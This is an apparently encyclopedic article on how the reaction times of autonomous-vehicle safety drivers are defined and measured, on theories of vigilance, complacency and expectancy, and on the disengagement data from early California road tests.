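# Safety-driver reaction time to unexpected faults in autonomous vehicle testing

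## What a safety driver does and what reaction time means

A safety driver is a trained person who sits in the driver's seat of a test vehicle and supervises its automated driving system, the hardware and software that steer, brake and accelerate. Companies use safety drivers when they test unfinished systems on public roads. If the system makes a mistake or breaks down, the safety driver has to take control before anyone is hurt.

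A safety driver's reaction time is the time from a stated starting event to the driver's first measurable response. Researchers, companies and regulators start and stop timing at different moments, so two figures for the same event can differ by a factor of two or more. Companies also train safety drivers by causing faults on purpose, and they could choose each driver's next faults based on the driver's history, such as past reactions, missed faults, experience and fatigue. Whether they should depends partly on what the recorded reaction times measured.

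### The job

California's current rules were approved on 28 April 2026, according to the state Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) release *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The text of the rules, the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, calls the safety driver an "autonomous vehicle test driver". This person monitors the driving environment, supervises the vehicle and the automated driving system, and can take over physical control at any time and perform the fallback "immediately". The fallback means driving the vehicle, or bringing it to a safe stop, after a failure. The definition does not specify how many seconds "immediately" allows.

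California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the driver has to watch events around the vehicle, the response of the steering, brakes and similar functions, and the way the automated driving system responds to its surroundings. These require different kinds of attention. The driver can see a pedestrian through the windscreen and feel a steering fault in the car's motion, but may have no sign that the system has failed to register the pedestrian until it should brake and does not.

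The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, published voluntary guidance on what it calls the "in-vehicle fallback test driver". AVSC (2019) makes this person responsible for safe operation while the system is driving, with duties to anticipate a failure and to control the vehicle if one occurs. It recommends choosing people who expect the system to fail, carrying a second crew member during early testing, and allowing, as a baseline, a 15-minute break for every two hours of automated operation.

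Safety drivers have a duty to anticipate problems, so their reaction time cannot always be measured. A good safety driver who sees trouble coming may take control before anything has gone wrong, which leaves no fault to measure from.

### How the job differs from ordinary use of automation

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Levels 1 and 2, the human does part of the driving and supervises the rest. SAE's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020) covers test drivers of prototypes at Levels 3 to 5, but not Level 1 and 2 features. The owner of a car with Level 2 assistance has to watch the road much as a safety driver does, but is using a finished product and needs no special training in how it fails. The safety driver supervises a prototype that is meant to do all of the driving, and the company is running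 the test partly to find its failures.

At Level 3, the driver may look away from the road, for example to watch videos (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles). The driver must still be ready to intervene when the system issues a takeover request (*When Context Dominates*, 2026). A takeover request is a sound, light or vibration that signals the driver to take control. AVSC's guidance distinguishes this "fallback-ready user" from the test driver, who must keep watching whether or not the system issues a request.

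Many takeover experiments put ordinary drivers in the Level 3 position, so their results could overestimate or underestimate safety drivers' reaction times. A participant watching a video may respond more slowly than a safety driver watching the road, but the participant hears an alarm, and a safety driver often gets none.

### Announced, silent and injected faults

A disengagement is the switch from automated to manual control, and either the system or the driver can start it. *Road vehicles* (2020), a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes separate processes for transitions that begin with a request and transitions that the driver starts unprompted. AVSC explains the term "disengagement" but otherwise avoids it, because people use it for any switch-off, including the planned end of a test or a driver's rest break.

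When the system issues a takeover request, researchers can measure takeover time, the time from the request until the driver resumes manual control. A silent fault has no takeover time because the system issues no request, so the driver must notice the failure from the road or the vehicle's motion. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, describe how such a fault might arise. A lane-keeping system fails to sense one boundary of its lane and starts to follow another marking on the road. The car drifts off course, but the system raises no alarm because it still calculates that the car is in its lane.

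An injected fault is one that somebody causes on purpose to train or test a driver or system. In *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018) fed false radar, camera and steering-sensor data to a driving program in simulation. AVSC recommends injected faults for training drivers on a closed course, a private track without public traffic. An injected fault can be silent or announced. It has a large advantage over a natural fault for measurement because the experimenter knows exactly when it began.

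### The steps of a takeover

Several things have to happen between the start of a fault and the point when the vehicle is stable again. For example, a silent steering fault might begin to push a car sideways with an acceleration of 1 m/s². The times below are invented but plausible for an attentive driver.

| Step | Time after the fault begins | What can record it |
|---|---|---|
| The fault begins | 0.0 s | Vehicle log, if the fault leaves a trace or somebody injected it |
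| The fault becomes perceptible | 0.4 s | Position and acceleration logs, with an assumed threshold of perception |
| The driver notices | 0.7 s | Eye tracking, indirectly |
| The driver understands | 0.8 s | No instrument directly |
| Hands or feet move | 0.9 s | Cabin video |
| An input reaches the vehicle | 1.1 s | Steering and pedal sensors |
| The vehicle is stable | 3.0 s | Vehicle log, with a stated criterion of stability |

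At 0.4 s the car has moved only 8 cm from its path. Noticing and understanding are separate steps because a driver may feel the car move and take it for a deliberate manoeuvre, such as steering around a pothole. The order can also vary, since in an emergency a driver's hands may start to move by reflex before the driver has worked out what is wrong.

The instruments measure the physical steps better than the mental ones. Steering and pedal sensors record actions directly. An eye tracker shows where the driver was looking, not what the driver took in, and Liang and colleagues note that driver-monitoring cameras are sensitive to lighting and to anything that blocks the view. Heart-rate trackers and other wearable devices pick up noise from movement. The same difficulty arises in ISO's report for the opposite transition, from manual to automated driving. The physical part ends when the driver's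 hands and feet let go of the controls, but the end of the mental part has no such obvious marker.

AVSC recommends monitoring and recording the safety driver's state, with real-time warnings. Depending on the system under test, the warnings may cover alertness, gaze, head position and whether the hands are near or on the wheel. Unlike a log of steering and braking, these recordings can show whether a late response began with a glance away from the road.

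### Where the clock starts and stops

The same response can have several correct reaction times, depending on when the clock starts and stops. The driver in the table took 0.9 s from the start of the fault to the first hand movement, and 1.1 s to the first steering input. If the clock starts when the drift becomes perceptible, the time to the first hand movement is 0.5 s. If it stops only when the vehicle is stable, which is where ISO's model of a takeover ends, the reaction time is 3.0 s.

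An alarm adds another possible starting point for measuring reaction time. Suppose the system detects its own error late and sounds a takeover request at 0.6 s. If the driver steers at 1.1 s as before, the takeover time is only 0.5 s, even though the car has drifted just as far. If the alarm sounds at 1.0 s instead, the takeover time is 0.1 s, which is too short for a response to a sound, so the driver was already reacting to the drift. Any reaction time measured from the alert, as in California's early road-test reports, can be distorted in this way.

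SAE's *Operational Definitions of Driving Performance Measures and Statistics* (2023) is a standard meant to make driving measures comparable. It defines reaction time as the interval from the start of an initiating event to "the first observable response", as quoted in *SAE Standards*, a documentation page for the driving-data analysis tool Pydre. That response could be the driver's hand moving on the wheel or a foot moving towards a pedal, so the interval does not extend until the vehicle is stable. The definition does not specify which event or response to use, and the Pydre page acknowledges that the response varies among the tool's own functions. A reported reaction time therefore means little unless the study specifies both.

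Researchers measure takeover time from the takeover request, but they disagree about when it ends. Liang and colleagues found two definitions of "the start of manual driving". One is the first sign that the driver is physically ready, such as putting hands on the wheel or pressing a button. The other is the driver's first conscious control of the vehicle, which researchers commonly take to be a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed beyond 10% of its travel. Their review uses the second definition, partly because earlier studies found that the time to physical readiness changes little between scenarios. A study that measures only until the driver's hands reach the wheel may therefore find no difference between easy and hard takeovers.

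Individual experiments also differ in which action marks the end of the reaction time. *DeepTake* (2020), a study that predicts drivers' behaviour after a takeover request, used the moment participants pressed two buttons on the steering wheel at once, and noted that earlier work had used first contact with the wheel or pedals. Mole and colleagues gave their simulator participants no warning and measured the time until they pulled a paddle behind the wheel. Both actions signal a decision to take over, but the driver still has to steer or brake afterwards.

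Some of these end points fail for safety drivers. If the driver's hands already rest on the wheel, the time to first contact is zero for every fault. In many vehicles the automated driving system also turns the steering wheel, so crossing a steering-angle threshold does not by itself show whether the driver or the system moved the wheel. Video or a sensor that measures torque from the driver's hands can distinguish the two.

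### Time budget and safety margin

A reaction time of one second is ample for some faults and far too long for others. Mole and colleagues therefore argue that a reaction time bears on safety only when one knows the state of the vehicle and the shape of the road. Two other quantities account for this context. The time budget is the longest reaction time that still lets the driver prevent harm from a given fault. The safety margin is the time budget minus the reaction time, and a negative margin means that the driver was too late. A miss is a fault to which the driver responds after the time budget has run out, or not at all. Misses without any response have no reaction time, so an average of reaction times omits the worst cases.

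The steering fault from the table shows how to calculate a budget. Let the edge of the car be 0.9 m from the lane line, roughly the gap on each side of a car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a lane 3.7 m wide, and count crossing the line as the harm. The fault pushes the car sideways at 1 m/s² until the driver's steering takes effect after *t* seconds. By then the car has moved 0.5*t*² metres and has a sideways speed of *t* metres per second. The driver now produces a net acceleration of 3 m/s² in the opposite direction. Stopping the sideways motion takes a further distance equal to the speed squared divided by twice that acceleration, or *t*²/6. The car stays in its lane if

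0.5*t*² + *t*²/6 ≤ 0.9

which gives *t*² ≤ 1.35, so *t* must be at most about 1.16 s. The driver in the table, whose steering input came at 1.1 s, has a safety margin of 0.06 s.

If the fault pushes at 2 m/s² and the driver can still produce a net 3 m/s² against it, the two distances become *t*² and 2*t*²/3, and the budget falls to about 0.73 s. With the same reaction time, the driver now misses the deadline by 0.37 s. This assumes the driver steers harder to overcome the stronger push. If the total steering effort stays the same, the net opposing acceleration drops to 2 m/s² and the budget to about 0.67 s.

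These figures are illustrative, and the model ignores steering lag, the delay between a turn of the wheel and the sideways force at the tyres. A lag of 0.1 s would exceed the 0.06 s margin and put the car over the line. The choice of end point for reaction time matters just as much. Measuring only to the first hand movement, 0.9 s after the fault, would give a margin of 0.26 s, more than four times the true one.

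Researchers also use "time budget" in other senses. Liang and colleagues use it to mean the time between the takeover request and the point where the system reaches its limit, which a designer can lengthen by warning the driver earlier. A silent fault comes without a warning, so the budget depends on the speed of the drift and the room available.

Mole and colleagues come closer to the calculation above. Their budget is the time until the car would cross the lane edge if the driver did nothing, and they subtract the reaction time to find the margin left at takeover. But that budget doesn't account for how far the car keeps drifting while the driver corrects its course. In the example with a push of 1 m/s², the car would reach the line after about 1.34 s if the driver did nothing. A driver whose steering took effect at 1.25 s would have a positive margin by their measure, but the car would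 still cross the line.

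## Theories of why people respond late when supervising automation

A safety driver can use up most of the time available to respond to a fault before moving a hand, either because they are looking away from the road or because they see the fault developing and wait for the system to correct it. Psychologists have studied such delays since the 1940s, mainly in radar observers, plant operators and laboratory volunteers. Their theories explain different parts of the delay, and almost none of the evidence comes from safety drivers.

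### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers missed more German submarines the longer they watched their screens, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked for research, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the task. In his Clock Test, published in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer step around a blank dial and reported its occasional double steps. The National Academies' review chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session.

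Researchers call the decline in detection during prolonged monitoring the vigilance decrement. In laboratory experiments, the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. If this result carries over to test vehicles, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's baseline of one break every two hours would leave a safety driver less able to detect faults for most of each stint.

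Evidence from driving simulators is mixed on whether people get worse at detecting hazards the longer they supervise automated driving. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) tested for such a decline. In a 2019 follow-up, detection accuracy dropped by 7 to 21% over 40 minutes, according to New Atlas. In this line of research, students looked for cars that had stopped at intersections with their front ends in the driver's lane, according to the radio station KTTZ. They knew what to look for, but no alarm announced each hazard. By contrast, *Mind the road*, a 2025 simulator study, found no overall effect of time or driving mode on responses in a hazard-detection task, though responses slowed slightly over time under partial automation.

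People may detect fewer signals because they see less well or because they have become more reluctant to respond. Signal detection theory separates the two. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate after converting each to standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose an observer at first catches 90% of signals and wrongly reports 10% of non-signals, then later catches 80% and wrongly reports about 4%. Sensitivity is 2.56 both times, so the observer discriminates just as well but wants more evidence before responding. Many vigilance experiments show this pattern, according to the National Academies chapter. Sensitivity seems to decline mainly in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals and fast events.

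For a safety driver, a false alarm is a takeover that proves unnecessary. If a company criticises drivers for false alarms, they may wait longer before necessary takeovers, and more rest breaks would not fix that.

The vigilance decrement also depends on task complexity. In some experiments with 6 to 36 sources to watch, it was small or absent over several hours, although people still missed signals. City driving may resemble those tasks more than it resembles Mackworth's dial. *In Search of Vigilance* (Hancock, 2013) argues that the decrement is better understood as a response to enforced monitoring than as a loss of capacity. Safety drivers are also required to monitor, so this account would still largely predict a decrement for them, but for a different reason.

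### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argues that designers automate what they can and leave people to watch the system and take over when it fails. Watching gives people little practice at controlling the process, yet they have to take control when something unusual is happening, which requires more skill than normal operation.

People supervising automation also lack current knowledge of what the system is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to step in at once acts on minimal information. Automatic control can also hide a developing failure by compensating for it. In a car, for example, automated steering might hold the lane against a steadily worsening pull to one side until the steering reaches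 its limit, leaving the driver much less time to react. To address this, Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

*Ironies of Automation* analyzes industrial process control, with some examples from aircraft, and reports no new experiment. Its claim that nobody can keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens comes from Mackworth, and later evidence on complex tasks is less absolute. Its argument about speed is harder to dispute. Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response would work for failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning. The steering fault in the previous section, with its budget of 1.16 s, is such a failure. For slower failures, well-rehearsed manual responses could give operators more time, but they would need frequent practice on a realistic simulator.

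Bainbridge also considered keeping operators alert by artificially raising the number of events, but thought it a mistake to do this by making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Lower trust is a drawback in a chemical plant, but some distrust may be useful in a test vehicle, where the driver is supposed to expect failure.

### Automation complacency

Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has come to seem reliable. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues tested the idea in the 1990s with volunteers who did several simulated cockpit tasks at once. An automated routine handled one of the tasks and sometimes missed a malfunction. Volunteers caught fewer of these misses when the routine's reliability stayed constant than when it varied, and they did much better when watching the routine was their only task. In 1996, Robert Molloy and Parasuraman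 found that people were poor at detecting a single automation failure, a situation closer to a safety driver's.

If a driver responds late because of the vigilance decrement, which grows with time on watch, the driver should be sharp after a break. If the cause is complacency, learned from a system that rarely fails, the driver may check the system less often even at the start of a shift. Most driving studies cannot separate the two causes, because time on watch and experience of a working system increase together. The researchers who ran the 40-minute simulator experiments have explained the results differently. DeLucia told New Atlas that people probably get used to the car doing the driving and become complacent, while Greenlee told KTTZ that the task's high demands on attention caused the decline.

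Visual Expert, a human-factors website, describes a nearly universal finding that supervisors respond more slowly the longer the car has driven itself, and adds that complacency increases with the level of automation. *Mind the road* is at least a partial exception. Most of these studies used Level 2 automation, and their participants lacked a safety driver's training or duty to anticipate failure. Safety drivers can still become complacent, though. US investigators cited automation complacency in the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona.

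Complacency is limited as an explanation because a late response alone does not show that the driver was complacent. Checking a reliable system less often can be sensible, for instance if the driver uses the time to watch pedestrians. Calling a driver complacent therefore requires a standard for how often the driver should have checked.

### Expectancy and the first failure

People respond faster to events they expect. In an influential 2000 paper, the human-factors researcher Marc Green proposed typical times for drivers to brake after a signal appears: 0.7 to 0.75 s for an expected signal, 1.25 s for an unexpected but common one such as brake lights, and 1.5 s for a surprise such as an object entering the road. These figures are for manual driving.

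The National Academies chapter describes laboratory experiments in which response times increased linearly with uncertainty about when a signal would come. Volunteers who trained with frequent signals later did better than those who trained with rare ones, whether the later signals were frequent or rare. A safety driver who trained on a system that failed often might keep some of that advantage, though none of those experiments involved supervising a car.

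The first failure is usually the hardest because the driver has no reason to expect it. After one emergency in a simulator, participants partly expect the next, so Waymo's researchers used only the first event from each of four earlier experiments to test their model of response times. Injecting several faults in a single session would likewise mostly measure how drivers respond when they expect another fault.

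Expectancy cannot explain all of the variation in response times. Johan Engström compared experiments in which a vehicle ahead braked and found average response times from 0.5 to 1.5 s. The time gap to that vehicle when it began to brake accounted for 88% of the differences between the studies. Assigning a fixed response time to each degree of expectancy does not account for how quickly the situation develops.

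### Responding to evidence of a surprise

The growth of an obstacle's image as a driver approaches, which researchers call looming, gives the driver evidence gradually. For an object of width *w* at distance *d*, the angle it fills in the view of a driver approaching at speed *s* grows at about *ws*/*d*² radians per second. For a driver approaching a stopped car 1.8 m wide at 15 m/s, the rate quadruples from 0.0075 at 60 m to 0.03 at 30 m.

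In an evidence accumulation model, the driver adds up such evidence until the total reaches a boundary, and then acts. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, give a common form of the model, which with slightly different letters is

d*D* = *k* d*t* + *σ* d*W*

Here *D* is the accumulated evidence, *k* is the average rate at which it grows, and *σ* d*W* is random noise. Strong looming means a high *k* and an early response, while a glance away from the road lowers *k*. In one of the 28 publications in the review, a model by Svärd and colleagues matched real crashes and near-crashes better when it gave looming less weight during such glances. This is one way complacency could delay a response, since a driver who looks away more often collects evidence more slowly.

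What counts as evidence depends on the driver's expectations. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) discusses several measures of surprise. The simplest is the negative logarithm of the probability the observer had assigned to an event. With natural logarithms, an event assigned a probability of 1 in 10 scores 2.3, and one assigned 1 in 1,000 scores 6.9.

Drivers who think a failure is unlikely can respond to it later, even though it surprises them more. In an invented example, suppose that drivers take over once a failure seems as likely as not, and that what they see adds 5 units per second to the log odds of failure. A driver who gave the failure a 1-in-10 chance starts at −2.2 and acts after 0.44 s. A driver who gave it a 1-in-1,000 chance starts at −6.9 and acts after 1.38 s, despite seeing the same thing equally well. After this failure, the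 second driver will probably be readier to expect another and respond to it sooner.

Reaction times alone may not show which belief or habit caused a delay. Bontje and colleagues explain that in models with a single possible action, a lower starting point has the same effect as a higher boundary. A slow safety driver may have thought a failure unlikely or needed more evidence before intervening.

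Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* describes a framework built on the same ideas: a surprise triggers the response, and its timing depends on how the situation develops. To apply it, analysts mark the first evidence that contradicts a normal expectation, such as "the car ahead will keep going", and then the moment when the evidence has become clear. For rear-end conflicts, that second moment comes when looming reaches 0.05 radians per second. The interval between them is the ramp-up time. From 36 crashes and near-crashes in everyday driving, the researchers estimated

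response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time

where the response time runs from the first surprising evidence to the start of braking or swerving. A ramp-up of 0.5 s gives about 0.87 s, and a ramp-up of 2 s gives 1.57 s.

The researchers then compared the equation with the four simulator experiments, whose average response times ranged from 1.04 to 3.16 s. It explained 62% of the variation between those averages, a fair result but based on only four points. More importantly for safety drivers, the 36 people were driving manually, with their eyes on the road and no sign of sleepiness or intoxication. The researchers left out drivers who looked away or never responded. The equation is therefore a benchmark for attentive driving and is of little use for estimating how often a supervisor will respond more slowly.

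Bontje and colleagues' review of the wider evidence has a similar gap, because it excluded studies centred on takeovers from automation and most of the models it covered pooled participants. Several comparisons favoured accumulation over fixed delays, but accumulation models did not consistently beat other kinds. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) supports accumulation. According to the review, removing it from the paper's model made the model's responses much faster than those of real drivers.

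Drivers sometimes wait as part of their response. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) describes a pattern of stimulus, wait and response that depends on the time left, the driver's uncertainty and the room available. A driver who sees an oncoming car drift over the line may wait to see whether it moves back. A safety driver who feels the test vehicle drift faces a similar choice.

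### When the clock should start

Waymo measures reaction time from the onset of surprise. In automated driving, surprise can begin long after the fault occurred and the danger came into view. Suppose a test vehicle travels at 15 m/s towards a stopped car. At 100 m the system fails to register the car, and no alarm sounds. At about 73 m looming reaches 0.005 radians per second, which Waymo's researchers use as the limit of what a driver can see. The driver is not yet surprised, because the system normally approaches stopped cars and then brakes. Gentle braking at 2.5 m/s² would have to begin by 45 m, so the system does nothing unexpected until it passes that point without braking.

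The driver brakes at 30 m. Full braking at 7 m/s² needs about 16 m, so the driver stops in time.

| Starting event | Reaction time to braking | Time budget | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| System fails to register the car (100 m) | 4.67 s | 5.60 s | 0.93 s |
| Looming becomes visible (73 m) | 2.90 s | 3.83 s | 0.93 s |
| Expected braking does not begin (45 m) | 1.00 s | 1.93 s | 0.93 s |

The reaction time changes almost fivefold, but the safety margin stays the same as long as the budget starts from the same event. Only the last reaction time is a reasonable estimate of how quickly the driver dealt with the surprise.

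However, measuring reaction time from the moment each driver is surprised would be a poor way to compare drivers, because a more trusting driver can have a shorter reaction time and still be less safe. For example, a second driver might trust the system to brake later, at 37.5 m, and take over at 25 m. This driver's reaction time would be only 0.83 s, but the safety margin would shrink to 0.60 s.

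A shared rule for what drivers should expect avoids this problem. Waymo's analysts use written rules for each type of conflict. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) proposes calculating excess looming, the amount of looming beyond what a model of human driving predicts from the vehicle's state one second earlier. A company could start timing the reaction when the excess passes a stated threshold, but this would show a departure from typical driving, not what a particular safety driver expected.

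### How failure rates and missed failures combine

The theories above suggest that supervision gets worse as automation improves. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, turned this into an argument about risk. The rate of failures that nobody handles includes a product:

unhandled failures per mile = system failures per mile × share that the supervisor fails to handle

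Suppose an early system fails once every 10 miles and its safety driver misses 0.1% of the failures, so one failure goes unhandled every 10,000 miles. The developers then improve the system until it fails once every 1,000 miles, but the driver, who now sees few failures, misses 20% of them, so one goes unhandled every 5,000 miles. If the failures are equally serious, the test has become twice as dangerous even though the system is 100 times more reliable. The two stages would be equally safe if the driver missed 10% of the failures in the second.

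The danger eventually falls as the system improves, because even an inattentive driver has fewer failures to miss. If the system failed once every 100,000 miles, a driver who missed every failure would leave only one unhandled in that distance. The danger is greatest at an intermediate stage, when failures are too rare to keep the driver alert but still common enough to matter. Koopman and Osyk therefore ask for evidence that the supervisor is alert, can manage the failures, and faces a pattern of failures that a human can supervise. By this reasoning, a company that relaxed supervision as soon as its system improved could be doing so at the most dangerous time.

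The multiplication is sound, and laboratory experiments support the general direction by showing that people detect rare signals less often and more slowly. But the percentages in the example are invented, and the curves Koopman used to illustrate the argument rest on hypothetical data. Nobody has measured how the miss rate of safety drivers changes across such a range of failure rates. A company can count the failures its drivers catch, but it may never learn of a silent fault that nobody noticed and that caused no harm. Improving the system also changes the mix of failures. If developers fix the obvious ones first, drivers may miss a larger share of the rest because those are harder to see, even if the drivers are just as attentive as before.

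The miss rate depends on reaction time as well as attention. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, varied the reaction time of a modelled driver in simulation. Reaction time was the interval between a warning or a visible hazard, such as the car coming too close to a lane line, and the start of braking or steering. The table gives the percentage of accidents the driver prevented.

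| Injected fault | 1.0 s | 1.5 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | 3.0 s | 3.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong distance to the vehicle ahead | 53.3 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 41.7 |
| Wrong steering curvature | 77.5 | 55.8 | 58.1 | 48.3 | 52.5 | 40.0 |
| Both | 70.8 | 70.0 | 68.3 | 69.2 | 60.8 | 53.3 |

The prevention rate was lower with a 3.5 s delay than with a 1.0 s delay for every fault, but it did not fall smoothly. For steering faults, most of the drop came between 1.0 and 1.5 s. With both faults together, the rate barely changed until 2.5 s. Some of the small rises are probably due to chance, since each percentage comes from about 120 runs and could easily vary by 4 or 5 points. The modelled driver followed fixed rules and always responded after the set delay, so these rates do not account for drivers who never notice the fault.

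## Reaction times reported from road tests in California

California's first testing rules, in force from September 2014, required each company to report how long its safety drivers took to resume control after the technology failed. The state dropped this requirement in 2018. The reported times average about 0.84 s. Unlike most data in this field, and unlike the reaction time Chen and colleagues had to assume for their simulated driver, they come from trained people doing the job on public roads. However, they cover only responses to an alert, in vehicles from the first years of testing.

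### The state's definition

California's 2014 rules, which Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014) reprinted in full, defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode because a technology failure was detected or because safety required the driver to take over immediately. Companies had to summarise these events every year, including the type of road, the circumstances and the miles driven. They also had to report the time from when the driver "was alerted of the technology failure" to when the driver "assumed manual control of the vehicle".

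This is a takeover time, so it excludes the time between the start of the fault and the alert. Suppose a sensor fails in a car travelling at 15 m/s, the system needs 2 s to detect the failure and sound an alert, and the driver takes control 0.84 s later. The company reports 0.84 s, during which the car travels about 13 m, but the car has travelled about 43 m since the fault began.

Silent faults have no reaction time under this definition. The rules also did not specify which action counted as assuming control. One company could end its measurement when the driver touched the wheel, and another when the software recorded the switch to manual driving.

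### The reported averages

Seven companies filed reports for the first period, which ended in November 2015. Google's cars drove 424,331 miles on public roads in that time and had 341 reportable disengagements, according to Automotive Fleet's *Google’s Self-Driving Software Still Learning* (2016). The software started 272 of them and the safety drivers started 69. Google reported an average response time of 0.84 s for "all measurable events".

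Google trained its drivers for these events, and the car alerted them with distinct sounds and visual signals. The company set conservative thresholds for alerts. Typical triggers were a broken connection between the main and backup systems, or an odd reading from a sensor that tracks the car's position or acceleration. Such alerts can come while the car is still driving normally. The driver then has to take the controls, but may not have to work out what went wrong or how to avoid a crash.

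Dixit, Chand and Nair (*Autonomous Vehicles*, 2016) analysed individual reaction times from Google and Mercedes-Benz, the only two companies to give precise ones. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (*Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, 2018) added a second year of reports and the times from four more companies.

| Analysis | Drivers and events | Mean, alert to manual control | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
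| Google's own report | Google safety drivers, "measurable" events to November 2015 | 0.84 s | Not given |
| Dixit and colleagues | Google safety drivers, 165 system failures | 0.83 s | Standard deviation 0.53 s |
| Dixit and colleagues | Mercedes-Benz safety drivers, 487 system failures | 0.84 s | Standard deviation 0.90 s |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Safety drivers at six companies, to November 2016 | 0.85 s | Long tail of slow responses |

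The analyses share much of their data, which makes their close agreement less informative. Three of the four rows include Google's first-year times. The agreement between Google and Mercedes-Benz is more informative because their drivers and vehicles were different.

Drivers at Google and Mercedes-Benz had almost the same average reaction time, but their distributions differed more. At Mercedes-Benz the standard deviation is larger than the mean, which implies a few very slow responses among many fast ones, since reaction times cannot be negative. If the times at both companies followed a lognormal distribution, a common model for reaction times, about 4% of Google's and about 8% of Mercedes-Benz's would exceed 2 s. The Mercedes-Benz drivers would then be too late about twice as often for a fault that required a response within 2 s of the alert.

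Of the 652 system failures that Dixit and colleagues analysed, 639 occurred on streets, at the kind of speeds found in towns, and 13 on highways. The mean reaction time was 0.83 s on streets and 1.00 s on highways, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data included only 10 reaction times for bad weather, 11 for the behaviour of other road users and 5 for construction zones. The paper's conclusions mention differences by cause and type of road, but none were statistically significant in its tests.

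The longest reported reaction time, nearly four hours from Volkswagen, is almost certainly an error. Banerjee and colleagues suspected a wrong measurement but could not check. Spread over all 5,328 disengagements in their data, that one entry would add 2.7 s to the average, so their average of 0.85 s must exclude it. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the driver's true reaction time was ordinary or slow.

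Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017), in *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, used reports from September 2014 to March 2017. They described a database of 5,326 disengagements but repeated the 0.83 s average from the earlier paper instead of calculating a new one. Their own analysis covered 26 crashes. In six, the safety driver had switched to manual control before the collision, and Favarò and colleagues attributed five of those six crashes to another vehicle's manoeuvre. A driver can therefore complete a takeover by the state's definition and still be unable to avoid a crash.

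Banerjee and colleagues describe a collision involving a test car from Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo. The car decided to yield to a pedestrian at an intersection but did not stop, so the safety driver took over as a precaution. With a car ahead and another changing lanes behind, the driver could do little except brake, and the car behind hit the test vehicle.

### Comparison with ordinary braking

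Several researchers have compared these times with how quickly people brake in ordinary driving. *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (Dinges and Durisek, 2019) compares the times reported from 2015 to 2017 with published results for car drivers and motorcyclists. Dixit and colleagues cited a 1997 study by Daniel Fambro and others, in which people driving test vehicles took 0.82 s to brake, almost the same as the Californian average.

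Fambro's participants reacted about 0.27 s more slowly in cars they owned. Dixit and colleagues inferred that people would also take over more slowly once they owned automated cars. Banerjee and colleagues added the 0.27 s to the 0.82 s and treated the total, 1.09 s, as typical of ordinary drivers. They concluded that a person supervising automation must be as alert as one driving manually.

That conclusion may be right, but the comparison only weakly supports it. Braking experiments normally measure from when the hazard or signal appears, so they include the time the driver takes to notice it, whereas the Californian reaction times start when the car alerts the driver. Marc Green's estimate of 0.7 to 0.75 s for braking at an expected signal is a better comparison, since safety drivers know that an alert may come and how to respond. The data do not show that a safety driver notices a pedestrian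 or a drifting car as quickly as someone who is driving.

### Whether drivers slowed down as the miles accumulated

Both research groups reported that reaction times rose with the number of miles driven. They took this as evidence that drivers came to trust the system and became less alert, which would fit the theory of automation complacency.

| Company | Dixit and colleagues: correlation | Share of variance | Banerjee and colleagues: correlation | Share of variance |
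|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google/Waymo | 0.161 | 2.6% | 0.19 | 3.6% |
| Mercedes-Benz | 0.122 | 1.5% | 0.11 | 1.2% |

The square of a correlation gives the share of variance it explains, so even the highest of the four correlations leaves more than 96% of the variation in reaction times unexplained. All four are statistically significant, but with 487 observations any correlation above about 0.09 would be. The first-year figures imply that reaction times were about 0.09 s longer at Google and 0.11 s longer at Mercedes-Benz for each increase of one standard deviation in accumulated miles. The second analysis does not independently confirm the first, because its data include the first year.

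A larger problem is that the analysis uses the whole fleet's miles rather than each driver's. A driver hired in the second year has no experience of the system but enters the analysis with all the miles that the company's cars have driven so far. The average reaction time could therefore rise with miles even if every driver became faster. For example, ten drivers might average 0.80 s in the first year and 0.78 s in the second, when the company hires ten more who average 0.92 s. If everyone has the same number of takeovers, the fleet's average rises from 0.80 to 0.85 s. Slow drivers leaving could also hide a real slowdown among those who stay.

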